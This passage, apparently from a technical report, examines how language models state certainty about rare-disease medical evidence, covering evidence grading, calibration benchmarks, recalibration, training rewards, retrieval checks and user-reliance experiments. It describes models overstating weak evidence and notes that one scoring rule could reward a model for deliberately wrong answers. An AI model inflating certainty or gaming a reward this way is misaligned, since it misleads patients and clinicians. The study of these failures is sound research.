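In genetics, ClinGen, a US-funded project, convenes expert panels to judge whether a gene causes a disease. The panels rate the link as definitive, strong, moderate or limited, and use other labels for links that are disputed, refuted or without evidence. A definitive link needs strong evidence that has also held up over time. *CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) describes how the panels score experiments. For example, correcting the defect in a human can earn up to 4 points, and a cell culture model up to 2.

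Even if a gene definitely causes a disease, a particular change in it may be harmless. Laboratories therefore classify each variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. "Uncertain significance" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the variant causes disease. According to *Congenital hearing loss*, new evidence, tests on affected relatives or a change in the patient's symptoms can prompt a laboratory to review its classification. A model that tells a patient "you have a variant in the gene for this disease" may be correct but still make an uncertain result sound like a diagnosis.

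### A treatment known only from three case reports

In an invented example, doctors gave a drug to three people with an ultra-rare heart disease and published a case report on each. All three improved.

The evidence starts with a rating of low because there was no randomized trial. It drops to very low because there are only three patients and no untreated group. Failures may also have gone unpublished. If 20 patients took the drug and three of them would have improved anyway, the doctors of those three might be the only ones to publish, and the literature would look the same as if the drug worked. A very large effect could raise the rating, for instance if everyone with the disease had previously died within weeks.

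Here are five ways a model could answer the question "Does this drug help?"

| Answer | Certainty a reader would probably infer | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The drug improves heart function." | High | Presents three cases as settled |
| "Ask your doctor to start the drug." | High | Turns case reports into a recommendation |
| "The drug may improve heart function." | Low or moderate | Gives no reason for the doubt |
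| "There is no evidence that the drug works." | Unclear | Ignores the reports and can sound like proof of failure |
| "Three patients improved after taking the drug. Nobody has compared treated with untreated patients, so the drug may not be the reason." | Very low | None |

As with trametinib in Noonan syndrome, the model can be very confident in the last answer although the evidence is weak.

### Comparing implied certainty with the expert grade

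The same comparison works on a larger scale:

1. Collect claims with a published expert grade, including plenty at every level.
2. Turn each claim into a question that a patient or doctor might ask, without mentioning grades or evidence.
3. Give the replies to at least three raters who don't know the grade or which model wrote the reply. Ask them how certain the wording makes the claim sound.
4. Cross-tabulate their readings with the expert grades.

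Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of treatments, is a good source of GRADE ratings. ClinGen is more useful for rare diseases, and the gene–disease part of *CGBench* alone uses its work on 860 diseases. Testers should keep a separate table for each scale, because a "moderate" gene–disease link and a "moderate" treatment effect don't mean the same thing. They should also record the date of each grade, since a model's answer may reflect newer studies than the experts had.

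Raters need to see the whole reply with the claim highlighted, because a caveat three sentences later can change how the claim reads. They shouldn't be specialists in the disease, because specialists might rate the evidence they remember instead of the wording. If a reply gets the claim wrong, for example by naming the wrong drug, testers should count it as an error and leave it out of the table.

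Several raters are necessary because this kind of judgement is difficult. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of replies and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians judged whether a model had applied evidence properly, and their individual kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Judging certainty from wording is a different task, but there is no reason to expect it to be much easier.

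Suppose the raters have read replies about 100 claims, 25 at each GRADE level:

| Expert grade | Sounds high | Sounds moderate | Sounds low | Sounds very low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Very low | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The wording matches the grade for 37 claims, overstates the evidence for 55 and understates it for 8. Most worryingly, 34 of the 50 claims with low or very low grades are worded as if their grades were moderate or high.

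Testers can also calculate an AUROC for how well the wording separates claims in the top two grades from those in the bottom two. The AUROC is 0.71, so the wording carries some information about the evidence.

Raters should also judge experts' summaries of the same claims, using the same process. If they find that the experts overstate the evidence for 20 claims, the model's 55 overstatements look less extreme than if the experts had made none.

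### "Likely", "may" and hedging everything

A model could avoid most overstatement by adding "may" to every sentence. If all 100 replies conveyed low certainty, none of the weakly supported claims would sound moderately or highly certain. But the replies would understate all 50 of the better supported claims, and the AUROC would be 0.50. Readers would learn nothing about the evidence from the hedges, and might ignore one that mattered. A test therefore needs well-supported claims as controls, and its report should include overstatement, understatement and AUROC.

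Readers also interpret the same hedge differently. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that in 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Colleagues who had agreed on that phrase had meant odds ranging from 20% to 80%. Some organisations define their terms, as the UN's climate panel does when it uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but a patient reading a chatbot's reply has no such definitions to consult.

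In medicine, "likely" can also refer to either how often a treatment works or how certain the evidence is. "This drug is likely to help you" could mean that 70% of patients improved in a large trial, a precise result with high certainty, or that experts are moderately sure the drug works at all. "May help" can likewise describe strong evidence that a few patients benefit or weak evidence that many do.

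Expert wording is not always consistent either. A Cochrane abstract on cholera vaccines uses the same phrase, "reduces cases", for the effect of two doses of one vaccine after one year, with high certainty, and after two years, with moderate certainty. A reader can tell the difference in certainty only from the labels in brackets.

Testers should keep each rater's reading instead of only the average. If half of the raters think a sentence conveys strong evidence and half think it conveys weak evidence, an average of "moderate" hides that the sentence is unclear. A plain description such as "three patients, no comparison group" leaves less room for interpretation, but it may not change what people decide.

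### How models handle reviews and summaries

The cholera abstract is an example from MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the full text or abstracts of the studies behind a review's conclusion. The models had to choose whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were insufficient data.

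The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models were more accurate when the evidence had a higher GRADE certainty rating. They did worst when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain, and in those cases they often chose a more definite answer. A prompt telling them to consider the study design and grade the evidence did not solve the problem.

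DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. This gap is less informative than it looks, because Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 itself decide whether each study agreed. If the model misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again when answering the question.

MedEvidence also doesn't measure how certain an answer sounds. If reviewers found with low certainty that a drug reduces pain, a model gets full marks for answering "lower" without mentioning any doubt. The benchmark is also limited for rare diseases because Polzak and colleagues left out reviews that found no valid studies, a result one would expect for many treatments known only from case reports. *MedMeta* (2026) has models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis themselves, which is closer to what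 a chatbot does.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at the wording directly. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles and looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- Dropping the numbers or limits, so that a finding about the study's participants becomes one about patients in general.
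- Changing the past tense to the present, as when "improved" becomes "improves".
- Turning a finding into advice.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad claims, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, 80 summaries contained one, so a general request for accuracy can make broad claims more common. Claude models broadened results least. For full articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times as high for models as for experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

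These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether a broad claim was justified. For example, "insulin lowers blood sugar" is general and in the present tense, but it is correct. Their coding is an easy way to find suspicious sentences about weak evidence, but it can't replace the comparison with expert grades. It also wouldn't flag "three patients improved on the drug", which may still give a reader too much hope.

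### Asking models to grade the evidence

Instead of using raters, testers could ask the model to grade the strength of the evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tried this with 22 open models in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. Six gave no usable grades when the prompt contained no examples. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22% on a four-level scale, where random guessing gives 25%. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity reached about 47%. Tayebi Arasteh interprets this as a sign that the models contain information about evidence strength that they don't express.

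The classifier's score of 47% is lower than the 49% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", the grade given to 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. The classifier did rank claims better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.72, but it relied largely on the words in the claims and did not generalize from one grading scale to another.

The models' 22% is also hard to interpret. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials. Software had sorted these trials into three grades by estimated risk of bias, but the models saw only a short statement of each result. An expert could hardly tell from such a statement whether the trial was well run, so the study is weak evidence that models can't grade evidence when they have the full papers.

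Rating the strength of evidence is difficult even with better information. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models judged whether trials had design flaws, which is one part of a GRADE rating. Their overall judgements matched Cochrane's for 57.5% of trials when they assessed the effect of being assigned a treatment, and for 70% when they assessed the effect of following it.

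Few studies have looked at how models convey the strength of evidence on rare diseases. The studies that Zhan and colleagues reviewed paid little attention to the quality of communication. The closest evidence comes from research on interpreting genetic variants.

*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on papers reporting laboratory experiments on variants that ClinGen had already assessed. The models had to decide whether the experiments were evidence for or against a variant being harmful, and rate the strength of that evidence on a four-level scale. When o4-mini gave a direction, it was right 96% of the time, but the two models chose the right strength only about 34–36% of the time.

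That gap is the failure at issue here, since a reply can reach the right conclusion but misstate the strength of the evidence. Some of the gap may come from the test, though. The strength of an experiment depends partly on how well other researchers have validated the method, which the paper may not report. Another model extracted the reference grades from the curators' comments, so some grades could be wrong. Both tested models are now old.

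Queen and colleagues tested eight models on related tasks. Reasoning models were better at extracting relevant evidence but comparatively poor at telling weak evidence from strong. Models also often misread results even when they had categorized the evidence correctly, so testers need to check the explanation as well as the grade.

*Precision Grounding* classes a wrong evidence code as a negligible error if the overall verdict on the variant is still right, but classes calling a benign variant pathogenic as a clinically significant error. A similar distinction would help in the cross-tabulation. Describing a variant of uncertain significance as pathogenic could lead to needless treatment, so testers should report that error separately from confusion between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic".

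### Taking the evidence away

If a model's wording depends on the evidence, it should change when the evidence does. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested an extreme change in evidence with 300 claims, mostly from news and politics. They first supplied the relevant evidence mixed with passages about other claims, then supplied only the other passages. Without the relevant evidence, two single models and two procedures that combined several model calls still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims.

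One of these was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, which a procedure rejected after finding a passage about a prank website called React 365. Still, between 63% and 81% of the verdicts matched the fact-checkers', perhaps because the models remembered the claim or because a passage happened to be relevant.

The smaller of the two single models gave a verdict on 203 claims with the evidence and 43 without it, while the larger one gave 146 and 21. The larger model gave fewer verdicts in both cases, so much of its advantage on claims without evidence is general caution, the same problem as hedging every sentence. Judging the models only on claims without evidence would hide this.

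Partial evidence can make models more likely to give a definite answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models passages that did not contain the answer to a question. Gemma gave a definite answer 42% of the time when the passages were merely on the same topic, and 57% of the time when they came from documents relevant to the question. Nemotron gave a definite answer about 99% of the time in both cases. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because each model was tested on questions it had already got wrong and most prompts repeated its wrong answer.

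A similar test for rare diseases could pair one question with three sets of documents: a randomized trial with 200 patients, three case reports, and papers about other diseases. The answer should sound most certain when the model is given the trial and much less certain when it is given the case reports. The answer should state that the evidence is missing when the model is given only the unrelated papers. The documents should describe an invented drug so the model can't answer from memory.

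Automatic checks that compare a claim with its sources could miss the difference between the trial and the case reports. Abdaljalil and colleagues' system splits a claim into conditions and looks for the sentence that most clearly supports or contradicts each one. It sensibly treats a neutral sentence as missing evidence, but its confidence depends on how clearly a sentence supports the condition, regardless of the kind of study. "Heart function improved after treatment" could score the same in a report on one patient as in a trial with 200.

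## How to improve a model's calibration

Developers can correct a model's confidence after it answers, change the prompt, retrain the model, or give it documents to consult. The table lists these remedies roughly in order of effort, along with the material researchers mainly tested them on.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibration | Solved cases | Medical image questions |
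| Prompting | The model's text output | Medical exam and image questions |
| Training on calibrated confidence | Access to the model's weights, many solved questions | General knowledge, mathematics, medical images |
| Training to notice missing evidence | Access to the model's weights, annotated records | Hospital notes on 18 diseases |
| Retrieval | A reliable database | Rare-disease cases |
| Checking that the answer follows from the text | Several extra model calls | General knowledge |

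Only the retrieval tests used collections of rare-disease patients, and they measured accuracy, not calibration. The other remedies could plausibly help with rare diseases, but this is unproven.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Platt scaling converts a stated confidence p into a new one with a curve that the developer fits to solved cases:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(p) + b)), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

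The number b shifts all the figures up or down, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with one number, T, which sets a = 1/T and b = 0.

In the earlier worked example, a model got three of five answers right at 90% confidence and two of five right at 60%. The best fit is a = 0.453 and b = −0.589. The logit of 90% is 2.197, so

0.453 × 2.197 − 0.589 = 0.406, which converts to 60%

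The same calculation turns 60% into 40%. As shown earlier, these new figures bring ECE to zero but leave AUROC at 0.60. ECE reaches zero only because the curve is fitted and tested on the same ten answers. The curve doesn't change the answers or their order by confidence, so recalibration can't raise the limit that a model's overall accuracy places on its selective accuracy.

Temperature scaling does less well here. The best T is about 6.9, which gives confidences of 58% and 51% and an ECE of 0.07. Dividing a logit by T can't move a probability across 50%, so the 60% answers can't drop to 40%. This is a serious limit for ultra-rare diseases, where most diagnoses are wrong. This limit doesn't apply when the developer divides the scores of all the options in a multiple-choice question by T, because the top option can then fall below 50%.

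*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on eight open models that answer questions about medical images. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of verbalized confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions. A stricter version of ECE, which puts equal numbers of answers in each group, was still about 0.10 after scaling for both types of question. AUROC didn't change. Byun and colleagues fitted each scaling curve on some questions and tested it on others from the same collections, so the results don't show how well a curve works on unfamiliar diseases.

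A correction fitted to less rare diseases can leave a model overconfident on ultra-rare ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average confidence was about 83% on less rare diseases, where it was right 41% of the time, and about 77% on ultra-rare ones, where it was right 4% of the time. By a rough calculation, a log-odds shift that lowers 83% to 41% would lower 77% to about 32%. The model's average confidence would then match its accuracy on the less rare diseases but exceed it by about 28 percentage points on the ultra-rare ones.

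Recalibration can also make rare cases worse while the average improves. Suppose 95 of 100 patients have common diseases, and a model diagnoses them at 70% confidence and is right 85% of the time. For the five with rare diseases, it states 50% and is right 40% of the time. A shift that corrects the common cases raises 70% to 85%, but it also raises 50% to 71%:

ECE before = 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.15

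ECE after = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.31 ≈ 0.02

The overall error almost disappears, while the error on rare diseases triples from 10 to 31 points.

A model's accuracy can also vary among rare diseases. RareSeek-R1 was right for 68% of its developers' hospital cases, but Yang and colleagues report only 29% for rare immune diseases. If it stated 68% confidence in every diagnosis, it would be perfectly calibrated on average but overconfident by about 40 points for immune diseases. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that assigns diagnosis codes to records. Overall accuracy rose, but the software still missed infrequent categories more often than frequent ones, and often assigned a frequent category instead.

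Developers can't fit a separate curve for ultra-rare diseases, because nobody knows before the diagnosis which patients have one. But they can add information that is available before the diagnosis, such as whether a phenotype retriever agrees with the model. If agreement adds 1.5 to the sum in the worked example, an answer with 60% confidence and agreement rises to 75%, while an answer with 90% confidence and no agreement falls to 60%. The original curve could never reverse the order of two answers in this way.

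Byun and colleagues took a similar approach, using a score for whether an answer depends on the image. The score raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across their eight models, and by 7.3 on open questions. On questions with fixed options, however, it slightly lowered the AUROC of one model's verbalized confidence.

### Changing the prompt

Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, asked models to consider how unusual a case was. In the more successful of their two prompts, the model gave its answer, a confidence and a typicality score A for the whole case, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical). They then adjusted the confidence C:

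new confidence = C × e^(A − 1)

For a case with a typicality of 0.5, a confidence of 90% becomes 0.90 × e^(−0.5), or about 55%. The other prompt asked for a score for each symptom, and the adjustments were averaged.

On 1,272 US medical licensing questions, the whole-case method cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.351 to 0.084. But much of the gain may come from lowering an overconfident model's confidence, which would help even if the typicality scores carried no useful information. GPT-3.5 got 50.6% of the questions right with this prompt, so stating 50.6% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.250, slightly better than the method's 0.262. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro also did worse with the method than a constant figure would have, and only GPT-4 Turbo did better.

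The formula is a poor fit for ultra-rare diseases. Even a typicality of zero only multiplies the confidence by 0.37, so a confidence of 90% can't fall below 33%. And a patient whose ultra-rare disease resembles flu may look like a perfectly typical case of flu, in which case the formula wouldn't lower the model's confidence.

Byun and colleagues later tested step-by-step reasoning, warnings about penalties for errors, and prompts in several stages, and found that none consistently improved calibration. Asking for several candidate answers helped a little on open questions, lowering expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.356, but Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042.

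*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar method worsened the calibration of the medical image model MedGemma-4B, raising its average ECE from 0.416 to 0.553. Combining answers to more and less cautious prompts lowered it to 0.280. A developer who has solved cases will probably gain more from recalibration than from rewording the prompt, although a prompt can still help a model abstain on unanswerable questions.

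### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

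To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, a model that states 60% scores 0.36 on average, and one that states 90% scores 0.27.

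Other scoring rules that reward honest confidence may not work in its place. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. It would score zero if it gave an answer that is certainly wrong and stated 0% confidence, so training could teach it to give wrong answers deliberately.

RLCR avoids this problem but gives only a weak incentive to improve on the hardest questions. If a model raises its chance of correctly naming a rare disease from 0 to 5% and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward rises by 0.0025, compared with 0.05 under the usual reward. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer at 0% confidence and earns zero, RLCR still rewards guessing slightly more than abstaining, though the guess would come with an honest confidence of 5%.

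Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 general-knowledge questions that came with passages, then tested it on similar questions and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other collections | ECE, other collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
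| Usual reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with very little loss of accuracy. On collections of unfamiliar questions, its error was seven times as large but still less than half the error with the usual reward. Questions about rare diseases would probably be closer to the unfamiliar ones unless the training included many of them. The separate confidence model, which learns to predict whether an answer is right, did nearly as well as RLCR, so developers can get much of the benefit without retraining the model that answers.

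Researchers have since varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage at chosen risk tolerances, which is closer to what is needed for deciding which cases to defer. With those rewards, removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped.

*CARE* (2026) applies the idea to medical images, with a reward for high confidence in right answers and a penalty for high confidence in wrong ones. The exact formula for such a reward matters. If a model gained its stated confidence q for a right answer and lost q for a wrong one, its expected reward would be (2p − 1) × q, where p is its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best by stating 100%.

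### What training did for medical images

Senoglu and colleagues trained two small models to state better-calibrated confidence without reinforcement learning. They showed each model every question in four versions, with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of correct answers became its target confidence for that version. For example, if it was right eight times with the real image and three times with the black one, its targets were 80% and 30%.

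The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, which they trained on questions from OmniMedVQA, the easiest of the three test collections.

| Test collection | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |
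| Average | 50.1% | 0.416 → 0.155 | 0.549 → 0.693 |

The average ECE fell by more than 60%, although ECE rose on OmniMedVQA. On MedXpertQA, the hardest collection, the model became much less overconfident, but its confidence still didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. None of the other methods Senoglu and colleagues tried fixed this. None of these collections is specifically about rare diseases, but the small models Jiang and colleagues tested were even less accurate on ultra-rare diseases than MedGemma was on MedXpertQA. Training of this kind might therefore teach a model to state low confidence on ultra-rare diseases without helping doctors tell which diagnoses to trust.

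One part of the method could cause trouble for rare diseases. To stop the model from using only extreme figures, Senoglu and colleagues also penalised distance from 50%. In one configuration, the weights were 0.7 for the true target and 0.3 for the pull towards 50%. If the model's chance of being right were 4%, these two parts alone would lead it to state

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 18%

which is more than four times too high.

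### Training a model to notice missing evidence

A model can also learn to recognise when a patient's record doesn't support a firm diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 70 billion parameters to do this and called the results ConfiDx. They used hospital notes on 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system, and took the diagnostic criteria from professional guidelines. To create uncertain cases, they removed some evidence from half the notes. ConfiDx had to name the disease, explain the diagnosis, flag incomplete evidence and explain what was missing.

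Before training, the best of the four models flagged 6% of the incomplete notes. After training, the four models flagged 59–66%. Zhou and colleagues also tested ConfiDx on notes from a second hospital and on six diseases left out of the training.

The ConfiDx paper doesn't report how often the model flagged complete notes by mistake, but readers can estimate this from its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision.

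| Test notes | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases used in training, best model | 66% | 20% |
| Second hospital, average of four models | 50% | 25% |
| Six new diseases, average of four models | 47% | 42% |

The last estimate is rough because it comes from averages, but ConfiDx seems to have flagged complete notes on new diseases almost as often as incomplete ones. It flagged 47% of the incomplete notes, while the untrained models flagged 5%. ConfiDx may have learned to flag more notes in general without learning to judge the evidence on an unfamiliar disease. The test on new diseases is the most relevant of the three to rare diseases.

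ConfiDx judged whether the evidence in 20 published case reports was sufficient with 80–90% accuracy, compared with 45–65% for five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. But the larger models received the correct diagnosis and its criteria, which a doctor would not have at that stage. Twenty reports are also too few for a precise comparison. When specialists entered their own diagnosis before getting help from ConfiDx, they got 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

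Extending ConfiDx to rare diseases would be difficult. Zhou and colleagues excluded diseases without clear diagnostic criteria, and a disease known from a handful of patients may have none. Repeating notes can help when training data is scarce. Trained on a random tenth of the notes, ConfiDx flagged only 15% of incomplete notes, but it flagged 53% when Zhou and colleagues repeated a tenth of the notes until the training set was back to its full size. But that tenth included about 140 notes per disease, more than most hospitals could find for any ultra-rare disease.

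Li and Gu made a model abstain more with even less data. They trained Qwen3-8B on one unanswerable problem, about a payphone call with a missing price, to behave as though its prompt had said it could abstain. Abstention recall rose from 47.8% to 85.9%, and needless abstention rose from zero to 2.6%. The test covered mathematics, history and science, so, as with the prompt itself, needless abstention could be much more common in medicine.

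### What retrieval adds

Recalibration and confidence training mostly leave the model's answers unchanged. Retrieval can improve the answers by giving the model text or database entries about the question. Yang and colleagues connected RareSeek-R1 to a database that links genetic variants, genes, symptoms and diseases. The table shows recall@1 on two collections.

| Cases and input | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
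| --- | --- | --- |
| 147 hospital patients, record only | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| 147 hospital patients, variants only | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| 147 hospital patients, record and variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| 5,213 published patients, findings only | 21.0% | 41.4% |
| 5,213 published patients, variants only | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| 5,213 published patients, findings and variants | 55.0% | 73.4% |

Among the hospital patients, retrieval helped most when the model had both the record and the genetic variants. With only the record, the gain of 2 percentage points was well within the margins of error of 6 to 9 points.

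The gain is much larger for published patients described only by a list of findings, but leakage may explain part of it. These patients come from Phenopacket Store, and RareSeek-R1's database draws on the Human Phenotype Ontology, whose disease profiles are partly based on the same papers. Removing that overlap nearly halved the accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' retriever on ultra-rare diseases.

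Yang and colleagues write that retrieval improved the model's calibration, but their evidence is about accuracy. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence if the stated confidence stays the same. A model that always stated 90% would be overconfident by 69 points at 21% accuracy and by 49 points at 41%. But retrieved text could raise the model's confidence in its wrong answers, so testers need to measure both accuracy and confidence. Yang and colleagues also warn that performance may decline on ultra-rare diseases, and they don't break down the retrieval gains by prevalence.

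Retrieval can't help if the right disease is missing from the results. Combining a small language model with a retriever may not help either if the model is much weaker than the retriever. Jiang and colleagues tried both a simple rule and a trained one for combining small models with their phenotype retriever, and neither was more accurate than the retriever alone.

Incomplete or false text can mislead a model. The open models that Pagadala and colleagues tested often gave a definite answer when the passages didn't contain it, and fake papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, led chatbots to describe it as real. Training can address the problem of incomplete text. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of their training questions, so RLCR rewarded the model for lowering its confidence when the text was insufficient. Developers could build similar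 questions from papers on rare diseases.

### Checking that the answer follows from the text

A model may appear to answer from a retrieved paper when it is relying on memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the names in the question and the text.

Suppose a paper states that a certain gene causes a rare disease. The program replaces the disease and the gene with invented names throughout, then asks the model the question again. If the model is using the paper, it should answer with the gene's invented name. The program translates this answer back and compares it with the original. If the model is relying on memory, it has memorized nothing about the invented names, so the two answers are likely to differ. Nguyen and colleagues do this with three sets of names and accept the original answer only if at least two of the three results match it.

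One method, Twin Worlds, was tested with GPT-5.1 on general-knowledge questions. On FaithEval, where the passages given to the model are misleading or don't contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time by default and 70% with Twin Worlds. A rival method that judges whether the passages are sufficient abstained 71% of the time. But it also abstained on 50% of the questions in MIRAGE, another collection, compared with 0.5% for Twin Worlds, even though GPT-5.1 got 91% of them right by default. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check, another method was slightly more accurate than Twin Worlds (66.9% against 65.5%).

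Nguyen and colleagues did not test Twin Worlds on medical questions. Their software replaces people, organisations, places and dates, so a medical version would have to recognise diseases, genes and drugs. The method suits questions about a named disease, such as how it is inherited, better than it suits diagnosis. A model needs its medical knowledge to diagnose a disease from "hemolytic anemia" and "kidney damage", and it couldn't apply that knowledge if those words were replaced with invented ones.

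Twin Worlds also doesn't test whether a paper is true. If a fake paper attributes bixonimania to blue light, a model that follows the paper will give the same answer under every set of names and pass. The test doesn't measure the strength of evidence either, because an answer can follow from a single case report as consistently as from a large trial.

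## How to test whether uncertainty signals change users' decisions

Better calibration helps patients and doctors only if it changes what they decide. People may follow a model's doubtful answers even when it hedges, or start rejecting its sound answers too. Testing for these effects requires experiments with people, and nearly all such experiments so far concern common diseases, general medical questions or tasks outside medicine.

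### The usual experiment

Researchers show people a set of questions with a model's answers, some right and some wrong. One group sees only the answers, while another sees the same answers with an uncertainty signal, such as a hedge, a percentage or highlighted words. The researchers then compare how often each group accepts the right answers and the wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means users accept the model's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so the experiment needs plenty of right and wrong answers.

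Some researchers also ask people for their own answer first, which allows two more precise measures. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use both:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their answer.

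If participants don't give an answer before seeing the model's, researchers can't tell who followed the model and who would have given the same answer anyway. But committing to an answer first may make participants think harder than they would when using a chatbot at home.

### How a signal can lower trust and help nobody

Suppose people answer 200 yes-or-no questions with help from a model that is right on 100 of them. The acceptance gap is the share of the 100 right answers that people accept minus the share of the 100 wrong answers that they accept.

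| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points | 80 + 40 = 120 |
| Signal A | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 20 points | 65 + 55 = 120 |
| Signal B | 78 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 43 points | 78 + 65 = 143 |

Signal A makes people more cautious. They accept 15 fewer wrong answers but also reject 15 more right ones, so they make no more correct decisions overall. A researcher who measured only trust, or only the acceptance of wrong answers, would mistakenly report a success.

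The even split between right and wrong answers also hides a cost. If the model is right 80% of the time in ordinary use, signal A lowers the share of correct decisions from 72% to 63%:

no signal = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72

signal A = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.63

If the model is right only 20% of the time, as the DeepSeek models roughly were on ultra-rare diseases, signal A raises the share of correct decisions from 48% to 57%. People would do better by rejecting every answer, which would make 80% of their decisions correct. Diagnosis is harder than deciding whether to accept an answer, because rejecting a wrong disease doesn't identify the right one.

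A signal can widen the gap only if it falls more often on wrong answers than on right ones. For people who know nothing about the subject and react only to a hedge,

acceptance gap = (U − H) × (h_wrong − h_right)

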